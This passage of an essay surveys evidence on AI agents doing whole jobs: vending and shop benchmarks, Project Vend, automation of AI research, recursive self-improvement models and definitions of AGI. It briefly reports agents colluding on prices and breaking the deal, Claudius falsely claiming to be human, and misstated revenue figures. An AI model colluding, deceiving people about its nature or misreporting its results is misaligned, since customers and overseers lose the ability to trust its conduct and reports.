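The work in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is much easier, but there is far more of it. The agent starts with a simulated vending machine and $500, and pays a daily fee of $2. It has to find suppliers, order by e-mail, keep the machine stocked, set prices and collect the cash. Its context holds only the most recent 30,000 tokens, but it can save notes and search them later. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the value of the agent's cash and stock at the end.

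Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who took the same test. Its runs covered nearly twice as many simulated days as the person's, but it also earned more per day. In its worst run, it made no sales and finished with $476.

In that run, the model treated a delivery as having arrived before it had, and couldn't stock the machine. It then wrongly concluded that the business had failed, sent e-mails announcing its closure, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee kept coming out of its account. Every model had runs that went off course, and few of those recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and the moment the context filled up, which fits the Marathon results. Sonnet wrote itself long daily summaries but never looked them up.

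A newer version runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that Andon Labs, the company behind the test, estimates a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 led a recent test with an average of $11,182, or about 18% of that estimate. The comparison is rough because three models ran competing machines on the same street in the recent test, which would hold down everyone's profits. The $63,000 and the $844 in the original test are also very different standards for "human level", since the first is an estimate of what good play could earn, whereas the second came from a person who had never seen the task before.

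The models in the August test could e-mail one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and was soon selling below it.

Researchers have since built several larger simulations. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests in which agents run a supermarket, a cross-border online shop, or up to four online stores with a shared warehouse. It adds its own test, with vending machines at several sites. It also points out that a final balance shows little about why an agent did well or badly. A run can make money through luck or by breaking rules that a real owner would care about.

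*BizAgentBench* (2026) checks whether the agent reached the goal, followed the required process and left protected things alone. Claude Opus 5 met all three conditions in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%. GPT-6 Sol's rate fell to 40.0% when it had to succeed three times out of three, which is a large drop for an owner who plans to leave the agent in charge for a year.

### A real shop in a lunchroom

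In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic also tried the idea with real customers by putting Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and took requests from staff through the office chat system, while people delivered the goods and filled the shelves. Under its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

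In the first phase, the shop lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* credits Claudius with finding suppliers of unusual items, such as Dutch specialty foods, and with starting a pre-order service. But staff talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

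Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the shop expanded to New York and London and weekly losses became rare. Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7. Claudius got software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory that showed what each item had cost, and a way to take payment before ordering. It also got two AI colleagues, a chief executive called Seymour Cash and Clothius, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise.

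Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a procedure requiring Claudius to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic fairly compares such procedures to institutional memory, although here the people running the experiment remembered what had gone wrong and wrote the rule.

The chief executive was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. In one message it reported $2,649.20 of revenue toward a $15,000 target and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. Some nights Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and so shared many weaknesses.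 The designer was more useful, probably because it had a separate job to do.

Customers could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Cash was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried the system, the system ended up offering everything for free. Wilkins reports in Futurism that the paper stopped the trial after three weeks.

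The models, tools and procedures all changed at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models. Anthropic adds that its staff had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have helped profits on its own. The Journal's reporters were new to doing this, and their results suggest that the novelty mattered. The models are now about a year old, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

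### One researcher and three of his tasks

A worker can also test which parts of his own post AI can do. In February 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI picked three tasks that he and his colleagues had done, and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an AI system to do each one. He counted a task as done only if he would use the output himself. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives his results and forecasts.

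| Task | Result | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | It worked, but many predictions were wrong and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | So many small errors that he would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The main text arrived on one of them, with invented footnotes | 10%, very slowly | Mid-2028 |

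The last task is the dullest and takes him about two hours. While the agent was working on it, the cursor drifted over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

His forecast for the website drew on METR's time horizons. He expected them to reach about a day by December 2026, but they had already reached at least 16 hours by May, so that forecast may be too cautious. For copying the article, he looked at METR's horizons for computer use that depends on seeing the screen, which are much shorter but also double about twice a year. He saw no clear trend to extend for writing articles, and he admits this forecast was closer to a guess.

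Even if all three forecasts come true, he doesn't expect to lose his job in 2029. The three tasks are only a sample of his work, and he didn't choose the hardest ones. He also expects to spend the freed time on whatever AI still does badly. For example, Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions, the hard part would be following up on a guest's answer during the recording, which nobody had thought of as a separate task. He concludes that forecasts that assume "this job is just doing Y" will usually be too early, because people often discover what else a job requires only after automating Y. He still thinks AI will be able to do the whole job a few years later.

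This matches Gans and Goldfarb's model, in which a worker shifts her time to the tasks that machines can't do. But it is one person's judgement of his own job, and people may overestimate how hard the rest of their work is to automate.

### The argument from learning on the job

The article task took about forty comments. A junior colleague who received that many on her first article would need fewer on the second and might need hardly any by the tenth. The model would start its tenth article the same way it started its first, unless somebody had saved the comments and included them in its instructions.

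The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel built an argument on this difference in a 2025 essay. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Employees are valuable largely because of what they pick up on the job. They absorb context, study their own failures and make many small improvements.
2. Using a language model doesn't change its parameters. It may adapt during a session, but that is lost when the session ends.
3. Rewriting the instructions is a poor substitute for practice.
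4. So a model that can't learn on the job can't fill most jobs, however clever it is on the first day.

For the third step, he compares the process to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, which wouldn't teach anyone to play, however good the notes were.

If he is right, premise C fails for most jobs, because a system could do every listed task as well as a good new hire and never get any better. The argument is strong for the data scientist, who has to learn which figures to distrust and what the sales director means by "churn", but weaker for someone who checks invoices against written rules that already contain most of what she needs.

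The usual reply is that a model can learn without changing its parameters as it works. It can keep notes, use a context long enough to hold months of history, or be retrained later. People keep notes too, and good notes can help a lot.

*EvoTER* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets robots build a library of skills from their own successes and failures without changing the model's parameters. Success rose from 53.6% to 80.4% in simulation, and from 20% to between 80% and 100% on long tasks with real robots. The library could also take in new tool functions that the researchers added later. *OpenLoopEvolve* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to a simulated business. The system proposes changes to its own working rules, compares the new rules with the old ones, and reverts if results get worse. It outperformed the same agent with fixed rules.

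Agents can also search a firm's records to recover some of what a long-serving employee knows, but only if somebody recorded it. *Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents on questions whose answers depend on knowledge hidden inside a company, such as a remark made on a call. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in 18 of 24 runs with one scaffold and 15 with another. GPT-6 Astra scored 13 and 12, and none of the other four models scored more than 6. There were only eight questions, but the gap between the top two models and the rest suggests that this ability is improving quickly.

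Other results support Patel. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) let agents store lessons from 800 tasks in a simulated household that a model had failed three times in a row. The agents then solved some of those tasks, but the lessons brought no lasting improvement on new ones. With one combination of model and method, performance on new tasks got worse.

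This doesn't necessarily contradict the robot results. The household agents learned only from tasks they had already failed, while the robots could also build on what had worked. Two of the three household models were also fairly small, with 4 and 27 billion parameters. And avoiding a repeat of last month's mistake is useful in a job where the same report is due every month. But an employer would also expect an experienced worker to apply lessons from one client to the next, which the household agents couldn't do.

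*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out that agents whose scores rise on familiar kinds of task may have learned something new or may just be making better use of what they already knew. It therefore tests agents in unfamiliar games, and compares games that stay the same with games that change.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that a growing history can bury the important parts of a long context, so an agent may not use a helpful lesson when it needs it. The million-token context in χ-Bench's Marathon did not help with 25 cases, and Sonnet's unread diary in Vending-Bench is an extreme example. Written guidance can still matter, since removing the χ-Bench handbook's instructions for utilization management cut GPT-5.5's success rate in that area from 32.0% to 17.3%. But adding worked examples brought no consistent gain across the benchmark.

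Retraining would answer the argument more directly, since it changes the model itself. EvoTER and Learn2Play Bench both leave the parameters fixed, so neither is evidence of how well retraining would work. Feedback at work is sparse, which makes retraining difficult. The sales director explains once what he means by "churn", and a model would have to learn it from that one remark without getting worse at anything else. A firm would also want its own copy, so that its rivals' agents couldn't learn from its clients. But where firms did allow sharing, AI systems would have an advantage over people, since what one copy learned could go to all the others. Patel makes this point himself, and expects very rapid progress once the problem is solved.

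The evidence so far suggests that step 2 of his argument is true of ordinary deployed models but that step 3 is too strong. Notes are not yet a reliable substitute for experience, though they improve later work, most reliably when that work resembles the earlier work or when a person has decided what to write down, as in Project Vend.

To measure how much an agent has learned, an employer could actually run the test that was only hypothetical for the freelancer. After six months, she could copy the agent, delete the copy's notes, and give both the same files and the next month's work. If the copy did just as well, the first agent would have spent six months completing assignments without learning anything that helped it do the job better.

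## The AI researcher's job as a test case

An AI system that took over an AI researcher's job, unlike one that took over a data scientist's, might go on to build the systems that take over other jobs. These could include systems with abilities that today's agents lack, such as learning from six months of experience. OpenAI aims to automate the AI researcher's job by March 2028.

The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote him in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to dispute the word "unquestionably". Today's argument starts from a machine that is less than ultraintelligent and runs roughly as follows.

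1. AI does the tasks of AI research in sequence, well enough to do the job.
2. Research speeds up, because a company can run many copies of the researcher.
3. The faster research produces systems that are better at research, so the speed-up feeds itself.
4. Those systems are good at other work too, and eventually at most of it.

If this is right, chaining has to succeed in only one job. Premises B and C could be true of AI research but false of accounting, and accounting would still be automated later. The strong reading would then hold indirectly, because chaining would produce an automated researcher that invents general intelligence, without anyone having to assemble it from office tasks.

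### What the job consists of

Epoch AI has listed the work involved in AI research, using O*NET as a model, and OpenAI uses this list to classify what its agents do. The list divides the work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

Suppose a researcher wonders whether adding worked physics solutions to the training data would make a model better at chemistry. She decides the question is worth a week of computer time and designs a comparison between two small models. She writes the code, prepares the data, launches both training runs and watches them for crashes. Then she judges whether the difference between the models is real and reports her conclusion to the people who decide what goes into the next large model.

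Most of these tasks form a chain, with each depending on earlier ones. If the test set contains some of the training problems, the second model will look better than it is, no error message will appear, and the analysis will be wrong however carefully she does it. The result of one experiment also determines which question she asks next, so a wrong result in March can waste her work in April. Watching a run and answering a colleague's question about why a job won't start are easier to separate from the rest.

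### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale a system up.

The company also published its agents' success rates on tasks set by researchers, as judged by another AI system. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. That doesn't contradict the claim, since an intern also works under direction. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

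By November, OpenAI was reporting how often agents finished tasks on their own. In October, they succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. The rates vary widely by type of work. The figures below for technical questions and training environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

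| Type of task | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

The agents do best at the work that is easiest to separate from the rest of the job. Some teams at OpenAI have held office hours for researchers whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has ended its sessions.

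If the rates in the table applied and failures were independent, an agent would create a new environment, launch an experiment and monitor it without help about 8% of the time. This figure is only illustrative, because the rates come from separate tasks of differing difficulty. They also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, and OpenAI warns that a change in those choices may explain part of the rise since March. Such a change could have raised the rates, as researchers learned what agents do well and gave them more of it, or lowered them, as researchers came to trust agents with harder tasks.

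The table does not cover coming up with good ideas. The researchers OpenAI interviewed about GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all the central ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes a small change with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Some researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was his but only worked well after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the central ideas.

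Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, according to the company's R&D Automation Index, which gives a single figure for the whole job. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the figure calls for caution, and "led" shouldn't be taken to mean "did alone". Anthropic's staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

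### Two unpublished papers

Outsiders have tested the whole job on a small scale. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. The researchers call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

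Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for graphics processors and full web access. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives a different kind of data from the data it was trained on.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. The researchers' only technical intervention was to fix a bug in the scaffold. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents completed a long chain of dependent steps in real conditions, which is good evidence for premise B.

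The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, close to those the authors had first considered, but dropped them after weak tests on small datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

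More time wouldn't obviously have helped, since both agents stopped early and left more than half of their model budget unspent. They also got plenty of criticism from an AI reviewer, which read their drafts repeatedly and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats until the claims were honest but uninteresting. To their credit, the agents didn't invent results. Kirgis and colleagues found that they started with more marketable claims and gave them up when the evidence contradicted those claims.

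Two papers is a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions, so the scaffold probably didn't cause the failures. But both companies have since released stronger models.

A harder problem is that nobody outside the companies knows how much AI progress depends on research of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat experts at improving a fixed score, such as the training speed of a small language model. If most progress comes from improving existing scores, agents could do much of the work without good judgement about research questions. If it depends on a few ideas that nobody knew how to score in advance, the two rejections matter more than the flawless engineering.

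### From faster tasks to faster research

A company doesn't need a complete AI researcher to benefit, so it is worth asking how much partial automation speeds up the whole job. Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. Anthropic ran into this limit in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck. As in the O-ring model, the remaining human tasks become more important as AI speeds up the others.

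The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated they were about twelve times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would be without AI. The company's models have been improving at about twice the earlier pace. Under the law, both figures could be true if people are twelve times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest. The simpler explanation is that the polls are wrong, and METR considered them very weak evidence.

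The doubling is recent and disputed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of an Anthropic report from August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research, but had not doubled its speed. In the private version, its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, which it thought more likely too high than too low. METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded in November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

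METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is a reason to treat METR's 80% as uncertain, though it doesn't contradict that figure, because the analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed.

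The measured acceleration depends on the comparison. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Some of Anthropic's gain may therefore come from catching up with other companies. On its internal version of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, OpenAI has progressed by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 that Epoch has measured across the field since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, although OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day by October.

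Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He also says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

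### When a speed-up feeds itself

Even a true doubling wouldn't establish the third step of the argument. A better microscope can double the pace of biology once, without leading to a still better microscope. Cunningham and colleagues work out what AI research would need beyond a single doubling. They call this further requirement *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that progress keeps getting faster even with no growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

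Let $A$ be the efficiency of the algorithms, so that $A$ doubles when developers need half the computing power to train an equally capable model. Let $\dot A$ be the rate at which researchers improve $A$, and $C$ the capability of the resulting AI. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage by which $Y$ rises when $X$ rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

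The first term describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is well below 1 in traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, because ideas get harder to find. The second term captures the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and the more capable AI then finds more improvements. The threshold is 1 because the percentage growth rate rises only if doubling $A$ more than doubles $\dot A$.

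In an invented example, the first term is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.6%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.7%. The total is 0.5 + (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.92, and progress gradually slows. If AI takes over more of the researcher's job and the 0.7 rises to 1, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up.

Bottlenecks work in the other direction. If agents can write any experiment but can't tell which ones deserve computer time, extra capability adds less and less to discovery, and the 0.7 shrinks. A shortage of computing power for experiments would have the same effect. The taste that Kirgis and colleagues found missing could therefore determine whether the loop keeps going.

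Using real data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual gain since coding agents arrived at roughly 9%. At 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point compounds to about a 3.3-fold increase in productivity each year, and a 15% gain to about a 7-fold increase, so the shortfall is large. But they also find that the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out that it will cross the 15% threshold soon.

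The 9% may be too high because it comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may be exaggerated, as the Slack polls probably were. The estimate also predates METR's November assessment, in which METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next twelve months. METR has little confidence in that conclusion. The estimate and the assessment aren't fully independent, because Cunningham works at METR.

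### From AI research to other jobs

The fourth step gets the least attention, and it may be the weakest for the question of whole jobs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. If an AI researcher is very good at making training cheaper, its successors could keep improving at that while getting little better at running a shop or dealing with a client. The measurements of acceleration don't rule this out, because they rely mostly on tasks with clear answers.

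The defender's best reply is that an automated researcher could work directly on what other jobs require. If models can't learn on the job, that is also a research problem, and thousands of copies working without rest would perhaps solve it sooner than a few hundred people. But some of the evidence they would need has to come from outside the laboratory. To find out whether a new model can learn a job such as sales director over six months, somebody has to put it in that job and wait six months, however fast the rest of the research goes.

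## Whether doing many jobs amounts to general intelligence

Suppose the AI system succeeds in the sales director's job and then does every other job in O*NET, including accountant, nurse and plumber, about as well as the people who hold those jobs now. According to premise D, the system would be generally intelligent. Researchers define general intelligence in at least four ways: by the work a system does, the length of task it can manage, its profile of mental abilities, and how efficiently it learns. Premise D is much more plausible under some of these definitions than under others.

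### Four definitions

The definition closest to premise D is in OpenAI's Charter, which requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The imaginary system falls short only because it matches people instead of outperforming them.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also defines AGI by performance, but divides it into grades. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise them in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. How the system gets its results doesn't matter, but according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), general capability includes learning new skills. The imaginary system would therefore be a Competent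 AGI if it could learn a new skill, and otherwise an enormous narrow system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this all-or-nothing division and propose five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo calls a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time $t$ for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short text, a one-hour AGI to diagnose patients, and a one-month AGI to supervise large projects and become proficient in new fields. Ngo thought in 2023 that existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs. A 16-hour time horizon on METR's measure doesn't make a model a 16-hour AGI, because METR uses mostly software tasks and a 50% success rate.

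Ngo stops at about a year because he thinks people can almost always split longer projects into parts that don't need the full context. He is confident about chaining year-long pieces of work, but thinks staying coherent within a month or a year is very difficult. One commenter objected that tasks of the same length can differ in kind. A person might spend a month summarising a 10,000-page book, or designing a new type of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and inventing the concepts needed to think about it. The commenter expected AI to manage the book soon, but thought the lidar would require new algorithms. Ngo replied that a good summary of such a book also takes a month of building up concepts, and that AI would become able to do different month-long tasks closer together in time than one would otherwise expect. The Remote Labor Index gives the commenter some support,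 because success didn't fall as projects got longer.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten broad abilities rather than on jobs. The abilities come from a standard theory of human intelligence and include reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each counts for a tenth of the total. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

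Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. Most jobs require training beyond what a well-educated adult has, so a system could score 100% on their definition and still be useless as a surgeon or a tax lawyer. A system could also do a job without the ability a person would use for it. For example, an agent can get a report right by looking up in a file what the sales director means by "churn", without storing a memory. Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability separately because broad tasks allow such workarounds. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't make clear whether performing when prompted is enough. This matters for jobs because a data scientist who did excellent work only when prompted would not be doing her whole job.

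Two papers object to averaging the scores. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory would score 90%, but Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that an average lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the scores, as in Kremer's O-ring formula, would solve that problem but give GPT-5 a total of zero, which seems too harsh. A person who can no longer form new memories is still intelligent, although she could not hold most jobs.

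François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill shouldn't count as intelligence at all, because developers can buy skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. Leaving out its weights, his measure is the average over many tasks of

$$\frac{G}{P+E},$$

where $G$ is how far a task departs from what the system has prepared for, $P$ is the relevant knowledge it starts with, and $E$ is its experience of the task. If one system learns to run a payroll from ten thousand recorded examples and another learns it equally well from a day's briefing, an employer may not care which she gets, but the second is far more intelligent by this measure. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

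The definitions also differ on two harder cases. One is a system that routes each task to one of a thousand specialist models. The other is a system that can do every existing job but can't learn a new one.

| Definition | Fills every present job | A thousand specialists | Can't learn a new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | AGI, if it outperforms people | AGI, since the wording allows several systems | AGI for as long as present jobs make up most work |
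| *Levels of AGI* | "Competent" AGI, if it can also learn new skills | Depends on whether the collection can add skills | Narrow |
| t-AGI | AGI for tasks as long as those the jobs contain | AGI, if the collection as a whole beats experts | Fails on tasks of about a day or more |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Unknown until someone tests the abilities | Unknown, for the same reason | At most 90%, if it can't store memories |
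| Chollet's learning efficiency | Unknown without a record of its training | Not AGI | Not AGI |

### A thousand specialists behind a switchboard

A hypothetical system could consist of a thousand models, roughly one for each O*NET occupation, each trained separately on records of its own job. A router would send each request to the right model. To a customer, the collection would look like one system that can do anything. But the models share nothing, so practice at bookkeeping would never make the collection better at nursing.

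It is doubtful whether this collection could do the jobs, though it looks like a clear counterexample to premise D. Work often crosses the boundaries between occupations. Wang and colleagues, who mapped tests of AI agents onto O*NET, found that 77.1% of the test tasks belonged to more than one domain of work. A thousand specialists form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, far too many to train on each combination. For example, the sales specialist might recommend phoning customers who have cancelled, while the legal specialist's memo on privacy implies that the firm is not allowed to. Something has to detect that the two results conflict, decide which to change, and explain the change to the other specialist.

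A simple switchboard can't do that. One that could, even for combinations nobody had anticipated, would be doing a manager's job across the whole economy and could reasonably be called generally intelligent itself. The counterexample holds only if most work uses a small number of combinations that engineers can prepare in advance. That is possible, since only 8.5% of the tasks in Wang and colleagues' sample spanned more than three domains. But test designers tend to simplify the work they copy, so the share in real work may be higher.

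Eric Drexler defended a more capable collection in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He called it Comprehensive AI Services. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, and people or other services combine the results. Some services develop new services. Drexler argued that the collection could provide everything people expect from a superintelligent agent without any single agent pursuing long-range goals of its own.

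His argument depends on separating learning from competence. In AI development, training can produce a finished system that does its work without learning anything further. People tend to think of the two as one ability because a person learns a job and does it with the same brain. When a new kind of work appears, the development services can build a new service for it without changing the old ones. On this view, the collection of services has general capability but isn't a general agent, so premise D is true in one sense of "generally intelligent" and false in the other.

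The obvious difficulty for Drexler's view is that the cost of hand-offs favours one broad system over many specialised ones in Demirer and colleagues' model. Companies have since built a small number of general models, but they often use them much as Drexler described. In the Bun port, for example, dozens of copies of one model each did a bounded piece of work.

### A job invented tomorrow

Suppose companies start letting their AI purchasing agents bargain with suppliers' agents, and need somebody to settle the resulting disputes. Nobody has done this job before, so there are no records to train on. A capable new hire would read the contracts, ask what each side had intended, make some bad rulings, and be reasonably good at the job after a few months. A system that knew only today's jobs couldn't do the same.

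New work of this kind adds up slowly. David Autor and colleagues estimate in *New Frontiers* that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in types of job that had appeared since 1940. If the rate was steady, just over 1% of employment moved into new types of job each year. At that rate, a system that could do every current job but never learn another would still cover half of all employment after nearly sixty years, and would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI throughout.

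The calculation probably overestimates the system. Existing jobs also change, often without a new title. And if AI filled every present job, people would have a strong reason to move into new ones, so new jobs would appear faster. A commenter on Ngo's post argued on similar grounds that AI that could do every current profession but couldn't learn future ones would not be "human-complete", because people would still have a place in the economy.

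Who does the learning also matters. If a system has to wait for engineers to train a new model, much of its generality comes from them. Drexler's collection is a borderline case, because the services that build the new service are part of the system, but the service that settles disputes learns nothing by itself. Premise D seems right if "most jobs" includes jobs that the system had to learn after its developers finished with it. If the list of jobs is fixed, the premise is too weak to support what people usually mean by "general".

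### Whether long chains already require general ability

A defender of premise D can reply that no system could fill every job on the list without general ability, because long chains of tasks require planning, noticing when something is wrong, and deciding what to do first. Agents often fail at these things, as with the bad plans in HORIZON, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to notice that a share price was in cents, and the unfinished cases in χ-Bench's Marathon. Accountants and nurses both need these abilities, so a system that could do both jobs would have something general.

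The objection is that training on recorded workflows could produce the same behaviour only in those workflows. Suppose a firm records ten thousand analyses of lost customers, and in two hundred of them the query left out everyone who pays by invoice. A model trained on these recordings learns to check for the invoice customers. It may have only memorised this check, even though it appears to be noticing a surprise. If the firm starts selling through a partner whose customers appear in neither database, the model may leave them out without flagging a problem.

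How well a system can do by relying on recordings depends on how long it has to work. Suppose one surprise comes up each week, and 95% of surprises are of a kind the recordings contain. In a one-week assignment, the system will nearly always cope. Over a fifty-week year, the chance that every surprise is of a familiar kind is 0.95^50, or about 8%. People miss things too, and they are seldom fired for missing one surprise. But the calculation suggests that the objection is stronger for short assignments than for jobs held over a long period. A system that did well for years in many jobs would very probably have faced problems of a kind the recordings don't contain.

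### Evidence on combining skills

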